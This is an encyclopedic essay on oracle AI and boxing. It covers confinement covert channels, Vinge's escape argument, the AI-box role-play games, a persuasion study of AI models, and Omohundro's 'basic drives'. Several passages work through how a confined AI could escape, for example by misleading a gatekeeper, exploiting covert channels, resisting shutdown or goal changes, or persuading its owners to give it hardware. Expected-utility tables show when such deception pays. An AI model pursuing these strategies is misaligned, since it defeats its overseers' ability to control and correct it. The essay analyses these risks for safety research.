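# Oracle AI: proposals to confine a powerful AI and ask it questions

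## What an oracle AI is

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main academic paper on oracle AI, defines an oracle as an AI "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". Most writing on oracles concerns a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. Its owners would confine it, ask it hard questions and read its answers.

In a loose sense, oracles are already common. A pocket calculator only answers questions, and it is better at arithmetic than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this example in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Superintelligence 15* (Grace 2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. An oracle that could take any question in ordinary language would be much harder to build. Anyone who can build a good one can probably also build a generally capable AI, so restricting the machine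 to answering questions limits how a general intelligence is used but does not make it easier to create.

Bostrom came up with the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate. It was in use by December 2005, when Michael Wilson, a member of the SL4 mailing list on advanced AI, described building an oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that "preferred" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion. Computer scientists already used the word in computability theory for an imaginary black box that instantly solves one fixed kind of problem, whereas Bostrom's oracle is a physical machine that has to work out its answers. A commenter on *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, complains about the clash.

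### From question to answer

Bostrom's 2005 message gives a rough specification for a single query. The machine should find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using only certain circuits and information sources, and deliver it as a ten-page print-out.

Suppose a cancer researcher wants to know why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug. She types the question into a computer and loads patient records and published papers. The computer is in a locked room and has no network connection or robotic arm. It spends five seconds comparing possible explanations with the records, ranking them and selecting one, then prints a ten-page answer. The researcher reads it and carries out any experiment or change of treatment herself.

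This arrangement has an input channel for questions and data and an output channel for answers. The owners can narrow either channel but cannot close it, because the machine needs something to work on and a way to return its answers.

Both channels carry more than the researcher intends. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question or data people give it. They could not measure how much they had given away, because the machine would be better than they are at extracting information from text. The tumour records might reveal how the hospital is organised, and the question reveals what its staff do not know. On the output side, the ten pages are meant to influence what their reader does next, so a system with its own aims could use them to steer her.

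To reduce the risk of manipulation, Armstrong considers limiting the oracle to the replies "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each reply would carry at most about 1.6 bits of information, whereas ten printed pages hold about 30,000 characters. This would give a manipulative oracle much less opportunity to influence people, but it would also give researchers much less information. They could not get a description of a new drug from a single "yes", for example.

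The box is the set of barriers that leave only these two channels open, and writers call the practice boxing or confinement. The word "oracle" refers to the machine's job rather than to these barriers. According to Arbital, people often assume that an oracle is boxed and treat the two topics as one. Armstrong lists "AI-in-a-box" as another common term for an oracle.

### Utility, and what the machine is after

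Early writers usually pictured the thing in the box as an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions for the sake of their results. The standard model of such an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent does not know for certain what each action will lead to, so it works with averages. For an action *a* it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given *a*, and adds up the products:

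EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total, which is the action's expected utility.

A hypothetical agent's utility equals the number of computers it runs on. It sits in a box with 10 computers and must choose between two answers. An honest answer lets it keep those 10. A misleading answer has a 2 per cent chance of persuading the reader to connect it to a network, where it would gain 1,000 computers, and a 98 per cent chance of exposure and shutdown, which would leave it with none.

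- Honest answer: 1.00 × 10 = 10
- Misleading answer: 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20

The agent misleads the reader. It bears her no grudge, and her welfare does not appear in the sum at all.

There are two ways to change the result. The owners could improve their precautions until the trick works less than 1 per cent of the time, at which point honesty pays better even though the agent wants exactly what it wanted before. This is capability control: limiting what an AI can do, know or say. Armstrong compares it to putting a human prisoner in solitary confinement. Or the builders could give the machine a different utility function, for example 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for anything else. That is motivational control, which shapes what the AI wants so that it does not try to cause harm. With the new function the misleading answer scores nothing, however gullible the reader, provided that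 escape would not help the machine to answer later questions more accurately. (That proviso turned out to be contentious.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the best-known early critic of oracles, supplied the terms "Friendly AI" and "Unfriendly AI". A Friendly AI has goals that are compatible with human welfare. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes its full form as an AI that foresees the consequences of its acts and cares about the same consequences that people care about. An Unfriendly AI has goals that are incompatible with human welfare, though it need not be malicious. The computer-collecting agent above is Unfriendly, and a machine whose only goal is to answer questions could be too. Yudkowsky imagines one that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because those take little time and few resources to answer. As Armstrong acknowledges, a complete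 solution to motivational control would amount to a Friendly AI, so oracle proposals usually settle for a partial solution and also confine the AI.

### Oracle, genie and sovereign

*Superintelligence* distinguishes the oracle from two other types of advanced AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very broad and long-term. Asked about the resistant tumour, an oracle would describe a treatment. A genie ordered to treat the patient would make the drug, give it to her and stop. A sovereign with the goal of improving human health might do the same without waiting for an order, and then go on to something else.

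These types do not differ much in what they could ultimately achieve, because each can more or less imitate the others. An oracle that writes a complete plan for a factory achieves much the same result as a genie if people follow the plan. A sovereign could limit itself to answering questions. The difference between a genie and a sovereign is especially small, since a genie given a broad enough command becomes a sovereign. Arbital classifies oracles as genies whose only task is to answer questions.

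The types differ in how people hope to control them. In Grace's summary, Bostrom makes a practical case for the oracle over the genie. A genie needs access to the world to carry out commands, so if its owners mean to contain it physically anyway, they might do better to withhold that access and ask for blueprints. A genie or a sovereign could describe its intended actions before taking them, which recovers part of the oracle's advantage. Grace doubts that such a preview would help much where the machine has misunderstood human values, because the future is too large to describe in full. A machine that cannot detect its own errors about what humans want has no way to pick out the relevant details.

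Armstrong calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. *Superintelligence* is more doubtful that oracles are the safest of these machines, partly because a machine that obeys orders or answers questions gives great power to whoever controls it. The two judgements are compatible. Limiting a particular dangerous machine to answering questions makes it less dangerous, but a world in which one person owns an oracle could still be less safe than a world with a sovereign whose goals are good.

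### Three machines under one name

Writers have applied the word "oracle" to three quite different things.

One kind of oracle is an agent that has other goals and answers questions because its confinement leaves it no better way to pursue them. The computer-collecting agent is of this kind, which can be called a "boxed agent". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had it in mind in 2012 when he described the oracle of these discussions as an Unfriendly AI trapped in a box. The second kind, which might be called a willing oracle, is an agent whose own goal is to answer well. Bostrom's 2005 message describes a willing oracle, since his five-second specification states what the machine should be trying to do. The third kind is a calculator, which has no goals. It applies a procedure to its input and displays the result, as a route-planning program does.

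The existing classifications do not distinguish all three. Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy, which LessWrong summarises, separates goal-driven oracles from goalless "calculators", but it leaves out the boxed agent because every goal-driven oracle in it has the goal of answering. Bostrom's book distinguishes a non-agent tool from a rational agent that can act only by answering questions, a category that includes both the willing oracle and the boxed agent.

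Much of the dispute over oracles comes from this confusion. The claim that an oracle has no reason to escape may be true of a calculator but is plainly false of a boxed agent. The reply that a clever enough AI will talk its way out is a serious objection to keeping a boxed agent, but has little bearing on a route planner. Whether a willing oracle would try to escape depends on whether answering well gives it a reason to. Yudkowsky claims that all question-answering requires goals, and if so, even a calculator might have a reason to escape.

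The early literature is mainly about the boxed agent, and Armstrong describes his topic as the boxing of "a potentially unfriendly superintelligence". Nobody proposed to build an Unfriendly AI on purpose, but developers could have one without knowing it, because good answers are weak evidence about what produced them. On an ordinary day, all three machines might print the same ten pages about the tumour. A boxed agent has no reason to give a wrong answer unless doing so serves its aims, and accurate answers keep its owners content.

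Inspecting the machine may not help either. Armstrong notes that teaching an AI safe behaviour by reward and correction is much easier than writing out a utility function that would produce it, but checking afterwards what the AI has learned is much harder. A builder trying to make a willing oracle this way could end up with a boxed agent and not know it. On this reasoning, arguments about the "unfriendly" prisoner describe a worst case to design against, rather than what every question-answering machine will be like.

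### Why anyone wanted an oracle

Oracle AI attracted people because giving a machine good values looked extremely hard, and an oracle seemed to offer superhuman answers without that step. Yudkowsky reports that people who reinvented the idea usually began by saying that if the AI just answered questions, "then it wouldn't need to be Friendly."

Bostrom suggested that the goal of answering a question, within simple limits on time and resources, seemed easier to specify than the goal in Yudkowsky's rival plan at the time. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. If the builders of a question-answering AI could also rule out crude disasters, such as the machine converting the universe into computing hardware to improve its answer, they could ask the AI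 for cancer drugs. They could also ask how to build more ambitious AI safely, and hear what would probably happen before they committed to anything.

Armstrong argues that an oracle's goal should be much simpler to specify than an autonomous AI's. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, so their designs would all differ. But they would all accept the same description of a safe oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately, so the specification does not have to settle their disagreements. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, as a rough measure of difficulty. He estimates that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle, though he does not ask readers to take the figure literally.

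The argument fails for many questions because an accurate answer can still be unsafe. Wilson had already objected on the mailing list that an oracle asked for a plan of action can reshape the world through the person who asked. An accurate account of how to shrink a tumour may also omit a side effect that the patient would have cared about. To select which effects to mention, the oracle needs some information about what people value. From considerations like these, the LessWrong entry concludes that a goal-driven oracle would need a full specification of human values, in which case its builders might as well make a Friendly AI instead.

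That conclusion is too broad for modest questions. Arbital describes a machine that reports only whether a mathematical statement has a proof in set theory. The machine would need hardly any knowledge of human values, and the entry accepts that people might be able to build it safely, but objects that nobody can see how to use it to save the world. Building an oracle seems to be a real shortcut for narrow questions, but less of one as the questions approach those that made an oracle attractive. Some later writers still think an oracle could be both limited and useful. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that a system with a limited domain might be easier to align and yet powerful enough to change the course of AI development, though it concedes that the system's answers could manipulate events.

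A working oracle would also help anyone allowed to question it. Wilson called it "hopelessly naive" to make one generally available, since some fool would soon ask it how to build a more dangerous AI. Bostrom agreed that access would need limits, but replied that every route to advanced AI raises the problem of who controls it. He thought that unwise owners without an oracle would presumably build an unsafe, world-changing AI directly, and that it might be easier to persuade them to ask an oracle a few sensible questions first.

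All of this assumes that the AI stays confined. Half of Armstrong's description of a safe oracle is that it remains in its box, and computer scientists had been struggling to confine even ordinary programs since the early 1970s.

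## 1973 to 2002: the confinement problem and the AI-box experiments

### Confining an ordinary program

The confinement problem was first posed for ordinary software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A payroll program, for example, needs staff salaries to do its job, but the firm using it wants to be sure that the salaries do not reach the program's owner. Butler Lampson, then a computer scientist at Xerox, called a program confined if it cannot transmit information to any other program except the one that called it. He thought leaks were a worse problem than wrong results, because a customer who gets wrong results has evidence and can ask for a refund, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

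A careful operating system can easily stop the payroll program from writing the salaries to a file for its owner to collect later. Lampson's subtler examples use things that nobody built for sending private data. The owner receives a copy of the bill, so the program could encode a few digits in the amount it charges. It could also alternate between computing heavily and pausing, and a second program on the same computer could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called a path like the machine's speed a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information at all. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but with a suitable code the message gets through as long as the program has some effect on the machine's performance. At one bit per second, a channel would carry 86,400 bits in a day, or about 10,800 characters of text, which would fill more than three pages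 of the ten-page print-out in Bostrom's specification.

Total isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because the program could not call on the supervisor, the part of the system that allocates memory and processor time. He proposed that the customer trust the supervisor to keep constant anything the program might vary to leak information, for example by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. The program should also retain no information between calls. A customer who found this too expensive could accept some leakage and limit its rate.

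The weak point is that designers have to find every channel before they can block it. Lampson saw no rigorous way of doing so in any system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his six examples only as the full range that he had been able to think of. He was still fairly optimistic. The number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and he argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible. (Formal attempts to define a leak-proof box for an AI came decades later.)

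An oracle is harder to confine than a payroll program because it might look for channels that its designers missed, while a payroll program can use only the tricks that a human wrote into it. Lampson's definition also deliberately lets the program tell its caller anything. He had no reason to worry about that, because the caller was the person he wanted to protect. An oracle's caller is the researcher who reads its answers, and she may also be the gatekeeper, who could let it out. Even a perfect solution to Lampson's problem would not restrict what the oracle writes to her.

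### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that a confined AI could escape through the channel it uses to communicate with people. He was replying to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house with only limited data access to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over several years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

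At a million to one, a year inside the house takes 32 seconds outside. If a master spends a minute and a half typing a reply, the prisoner has almost three years to plan the next message.

But only the prisoner's thinking speeds up. Ten years of captivity last a little over five minutes outside, enough time for a person who reads 240 words a minute to read about 1,300 words. If the same person spent the five minutes typing, the prisoner would get perhaps 200 words back. So the prisoner has a decade to polish a letter of a few pages, but very little evidence about how the masters react to letters. If the trick depends on what a particular reader fears or whom she trusts, more years of thought don't supply those facts. A good enough reasoner could infer more from the facts it has, as Armstrong argued about questions and data, but that advantage comes from intelligence and not simply from speed.

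The masters can also switch the machine off between questions and erase its memory after each answer, much as Lampson required of any confined program. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting an oracle to prevent certain long-term plans from emerging. Resetting doesn't fully answer Vinge, because at his ratio of machine to human thinking speed, Bostrom's five-second query would still give the machine the equivalent of 58 days to think.

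Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is merely fast, and he doubted that speed alone amounts to much. He asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight for a dog's mind run at very high speed. The same doubt applies to the comparison with a prisoner in a house. A fast human prisoner gets out only if a human, given enough time, could think of a message that would work on these masters, and Vinge assumes that such a message exists. He presumably expected a machine that was smarter as well as faster to do better still, but the comparison doesn't show this, since its prisoner is an ordinary person with a great deal of time.

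He also objected to Drexler's alternative of building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe, he argued, would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous model. The objection applies about as well to a box. An oracle that its owners reset after every five-second answer is less convenient than one they leave running with a good memory, and a rival firm may skip the precautions.

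### Yudkowsky's case against the "adversarial attitude"

Anybody locked in a house wants to get out, and Vinge's readers would have assumed without noticing that a confined AI wants the same. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document nearly as long as a book, argued that people constantly make this mistake about AI, worrying about it as they would about a human servant who might rebel. He called this the "adversarial attitude".

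His explanation is that human ancestors lived in tribes where politics largely decided who got food and mates, so people evolved instincts to detect exploitation, resent it and overthrow the chief when the chance came. Such instincts are complex and do not arise in a computer program by accident. An AI might still do something that humans would regard as hostile, but it would not be acting out of hidden resentment.

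Yudkowsky saw the same mistake in stories about wishes. A djinn understands what its master wants but twists the wording out of spite, while a golem follows its instructions mechanically and digs a ditch ten miles long. He thought most discussion of AI safety repeated the djinn story, with one person drafting a command full of special clauses and another finding a malicious reading of it. But a person who decides to cross the street doesn't worry that she will interpret this as paving it over, because the wish and the interpretation come from the same mind. Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to aim for this relationship, which he called "unity of will". The AI would generate the same wishes as an idealised altruistic human, without anyone having to impose commands on it from outside.

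On this view, planning how to restrain a hostile machine is misplaced effort, because the real failure happens long before, when the machine's goals go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He also expected AIs to improve themselves far beyond the human level, and he thought it cautious to assume that nobody could constrain them by force. A safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs might work well for a while and would then fail completely. A self-modifying AI can also remove anything its builders add, so only the features it would restore itself will last.

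Yudkowsky still favored safeguards. A stray burst of radiation could flip a bit in the AI's memory and change its goals. A Friendly AI would want to prevent that as much as its programmers would, so he expected it to help them design the protection.

The argument about instincts is a good one, but it weakens the case for a box less than it might seem to, because the computer-collecting agent described earlier misleads its reader without resenting anybody. Yudkowsky did not deny this kind of danger. He objected that people had learned from films to worry about the wrong things.

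How useful confinement is depends on how much more intelligent the AI is than the people confining it. Against a vastly more intelligent AI, it may well be useless. But builders will first learn whether they got the goals right when they test early versions, which may not be much more intelligent than they are, and confinement is most useful then. Safeguards that rely on the AI's cooperation can also fail, because an AI whose goals had gone wrong without anyone noticing could have every reason to tell its programmers that it agreed with the precautions.

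### Five games

People kept proposing to confine AIs, and in March 2002, nine months after the release of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky began playing the part of a hostile AI himself. This followed an exchange that went roughly as follows. Someone suggested keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky replied that a superhuman AI would convince them to let it out, because humans are not secure. The other person could not imagine any argument that would persuade him, and said he could always refuse. Yudkowsky then offered a bet. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with Yudkowsky as the AI and the sceptic as gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay.

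Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean did so in July for $20. Both let the AI out.

The two sides had agreed on nothing beforehand except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules only after the McFadzean game. He added that he had kept to the AI player's part of them in both games, and wished that he had thought of specifying the gatekeeper's part earlier. The main rules are these:

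- The AI player may lie and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper any inducement in real life.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A trick that gets him to type the words does not count, and neither does a blueprint or network connection that a real AI could use to get loose.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including illogic and flat refusal.
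- The AI player decides the outcome of any test inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can hand one over and it works. If he wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has sole authority to release the AI and cannot consult real friends.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky justified the secrecy by saying that outsiders who read what had happened to the gatekeeper would tell themselves they would not have fallen for it.

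In 2008 he disclosed three more games. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. Forum members later named the gatekeepers as Carl Shulman, who released him, and Russell Wallace and D. Alex, who did not.

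*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reports that the AI was released in three of five attempts. That count matches Yudkowsky's own accounts, but other details do not. The paper cites his 2002 write-up, which covers only the Russell and McFadzean games, and it describes a $10 reward for holding out, which was the stake only in the Russell game. The difference in stakes matters because Russell and McFadzean gave up a few dollars they would otherwise have won, while the later gatekeepers stood to lose thousands of their own.

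Five games are too few to show that serious money makes people immune to persuasion, even though both low-stakes games ended in release and two of the three high-stakes games did not. If the three releases had been distributed at random among the five games, there would have been a 30% chance that both low-stakes games ended in release. The players also differed in ways other than the money at stake. In 2002 Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, whereas he thought that those who later offered large sums were mostly curious.

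Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, and then drew up amended rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a failure to persuade an anonymous gatekeeper to release the AI; the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. Nobody knows how many other games went unreported, so the published results cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

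### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they are still quite good evidence for one narrow claim. The 2002 gatekeepers had said they could not imagine being persuaded to release the AI, and then they released it. One release is enough to show that words can sometimes persuade a determined person, and two or three suggest that people judge their own resistance poorly.

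We can learn almost nothing from the games about how often a gatekeeper would release the AI. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of humanity, three releases would fit a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). They were far from a random sample, because all of them were already interested enough in the question to seek out the game.

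The secrecy of the experiments is a worse problem than their small number. Yudkowsky says he bribed nobody, and nothing in the record contradicts him, but outsiders cannot check why the gatekeepers agreed to release the AI. A reason that persuades someone in a game among acquaintances might not persuade a person who believes a real release could kill everyone. As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, one of Yudkowsky's early readers, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game to see how firmly he was committed to keeping the AI confined.

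One success counts for more in security than it would in psychology, because a real gatekeeper would talk to the machine many times. If each conversation carries an independent chance *p* of release, the chance of at least one release in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance that the gatekeeper gives way at least once in 100 conversations is 63 per cent. If a second gatekeeper must also agree, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving way, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000 per conversation and about 1 per cent over 100 conversations. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an AI could use one gatekeeper to persuade the other. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants worth testing, but said he did not have time to run them.

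The rules also make the game a poor imitation of a real box. A real AI could be far more persuasive than any human player, would have months instead of hours, and could escape through a blueprint or a careless technician. But a real gatekeeper could end the conversation, test the cancer cure himself and talk to colleagues. A commenter on one of the later games said he would tell a real AI that he wanted to think overnight and ask some other smart people, which the game does not really allow.

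*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) compares the human side of a box with ordinary security. Most research on human error in security concerns laypeople or staff scattered through a large company. Very few people would need to talk to a confined AI, so the problem is easier because its owners could screen and train them carefully. However, the action that releases the AI may look harmless, especially to a non-expert who does not know why plugging something in matters. The AI-box experiments deliberately excluded that kind of release and did not test trained gatekeepers.

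### Measuring persuasion by machines

In the 2002 AI-box experiments, a human had to play the AI. Researchers can now measure how persuasive real systems are, though so far on much milder questions than whether to release an AI. AI persuasiveness has risen quickly. An autonomous debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters, and a 2023 review of many studies found early AI systems about as persuasive as people on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and reports that AI was more persuasive than experts in written conversations.

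The researchers ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

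The human side was strong. The laypeople included the winners of a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

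| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are measured against the control group. In coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. (The last row uses the AI's score from the coaching experiment alone. On a comparable basis, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.) None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

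Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well.

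Like Vinge's prisoner, the AI was a fast mind communicating through a slow channel, and it was only about as persuasive as a very good human. But the experiment varied how much the AI could write, not how long it could think about each reply. Vinge's prisoner benefits from years of planning between messages, and no model in the experiment had anything comparable.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

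When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### From survey participants to a gatekeeper

Unlike trained gatekeepers, these participants had no orders to resist, had made no commitment in advance, and lost at most £1 by changing their minds. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale does not translate into a probability that someone will open a box. The share of people who changed sides is a closer comparison. Of the participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, against 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. A person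 who has resolved to refuse, and who knows why, should be much harder to persuade than someone with an opinion about UK policy, but the experiments did not measure how much harder.

Knowing that the other party is an AI may give a gatekeeper little protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Gatekeepers also cannot rely on a feeling of being lied to, because the proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A gatekeeper would therefore need some way to check claims outside the conversation, which the box game prevents by letting the AI player dictate the result of every test.

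Limiting the length and speed of an oracle's messages looks worthwhile on this evidence, but it only made the AI as persuasive as coached debaters, who still moved people by almost 10 points. Yudkowsky, playing the AI in the AI-box experiments, typed at human speed and was still let out three times.

Because the effect fades, a different precaution would be to require the gatekeeper to agree to a release twice, several months apart, with no contact with the machine in between. Much of the effect of one conversation would have worn off by the second decision. Requiring a delay is also easy. It would help less if the gatekeeper kept talking to the machine every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

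In a well-known case from 2022, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to investigate whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), he began to suspect during repeated conversations with the model that it was sentient, and after more of them he decided that it was. Deciding to release a dangerous machine would be a much bigger step than this one man's change of belief, but he came to his belief without Google or anyone else trying to convince him.

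## 2008: the argument that a question-answerer still has goals

The players in the AI-box experiments assumed that the AI wanted to get out. Many people who proposed oracles hoped to avoid this problem by building a machine with no goals, which would have no reason to talk anyone into anything. Yudkowsky replied in *Dreams of Friendliness*, posted in August 2008, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think.

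### The argument in steps

The post is informal, but its argument comes to roughly this:

1. Good answers are rare. Almost all possible responses to a hard question are wrong or meaningless.
2. Finding something so rare takes strong optimization, meaning a process that can hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities.
3. Strong optimization produces instrumental goals. To answer well, the machine has to choose efficient methods, acquire information and improve its own code.
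4. An oracle is therefore a powerful optimizer with goals, and if it does not share human values it is dangerous, even if it only "wants to answer questions".

The first premise is hard to dispute. Bostrom's ten-page print-out has 30,000 characters. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are 27^30,000 ways to fill it, a number with almost 43,000 digits. Hardly any of those print-outs would help a cancer researcher.

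Yudkowsky thought that people overlook the second premise because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who hears "what time is it?" and replies "7:30" does not notice having a goal. But the reply depends on her intricate brain, the skill of turning her head, which she learned as a crawling infant, and a well-designed watch that she bought.

The watch is also a problem for the argument. It picks the right minute out of 720 on its dial and wants nothing, because the watchmaker did the optimizing beforehand. A calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers finds one answer among about 10^20 in the same way. But designers can do the work in advance only when they already know a procedure, and nobody knows one for inventing cancer drugs. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for hard, open-ended questions than for easy ones. (Those hard questions are, unfortunately, the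 ones that made people want an oracle.)

### Omohundro's chess robot

The instrumental goals in the third premise could be of two kinds. Some concern the machine's own thinking, such as which method to try first. Others concern the outside world, such as getting more computers, and these are the ones that would make an oracle dangerous. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that a machine would have goals of this second kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which considers a robot with the apparently harmless goal of playing chess.

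The chess-playing robot can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would play less chess if somebody changed its goal to include checkers, so it has a reason to resist the change. Faster code and more hardware would help it play better. These reasons require only a goal and some ability to foresee what would get in its way. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", which his abstract describes as "present unless explicitly counteracted".

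He doubted that barriers would counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he argues that an intelligent system would treat a ban on modifying its code as a problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computing, or add a layer of software on top of its original code and modify only that layer.

Actual chess programs don't behave this way. A commenter on a later essay points out that a chess program plans very well within the game but will not try to stop him if he flips the board over or swaps the pieces partway through. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) similarly argues that a program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined. A chess program's search space includes positions and legal moves but not the power switch.

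Omohundro had a different sort of machine in mind, since he defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* illustrates the difference with a chain of events in which a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car to fetch milk from the supermarket. A chess program considers only the start of this chain, while Omohundro's robot can follow all of it. His argument is sound for machines that plan across the whole chain, but an oracle may not have to be one of them.

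### When an oracle would seek more hardware

Suppose that an oracle's utility is the number of questions it answers correctly. Its expected accuracy is 0.80 on its present hardware and 0.95 on better hardware. It has no way to get the better hardware except to spend one answer persuading the reader to install it, and that answer scores zero. If the persuasion always works, its expected scores over *n* questions are:

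- Keep the present hardware: 0.80 × n
- Get better hardware: 0.95 × (n − 1)

| Questions that count | Keep the present hardware | Get better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 5.60 | 5.70 |
| 100 | 80.00 | 94.05 |

An oracle that counts only the current question will answer it, but one with seven or more questions at stake will try to get more hardware. The calculation favours neither lying nor honestly asking for more processors, so the oracle will use whichever works more often.

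The result also depends on what happens when persuasion fails. Suppose that persuasion works only 10 per cent of the time and that a failed attempt only wastes one answer. Over 100 questions, the oracle expects 99 × (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80), or about 80.7 correct answers if it tries, so it still does. If the owners permanently shut it down after a failed attempt, it expects only 9.4 correct answers from trying, so it doesn't try. Trying would then be worthwhile only if persuasion worked more than 85 per cent of the time.

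Planning beyond the present question matters here because the hardware arrives too late to help with that question. Without a deadline, even a single question can give the oracle a reason to acquire the hardware, since it could delay its answer until the new processors were running and score 0.95 instead of 0.80. A time limit like Bostrom's five seconds prevents that delay.

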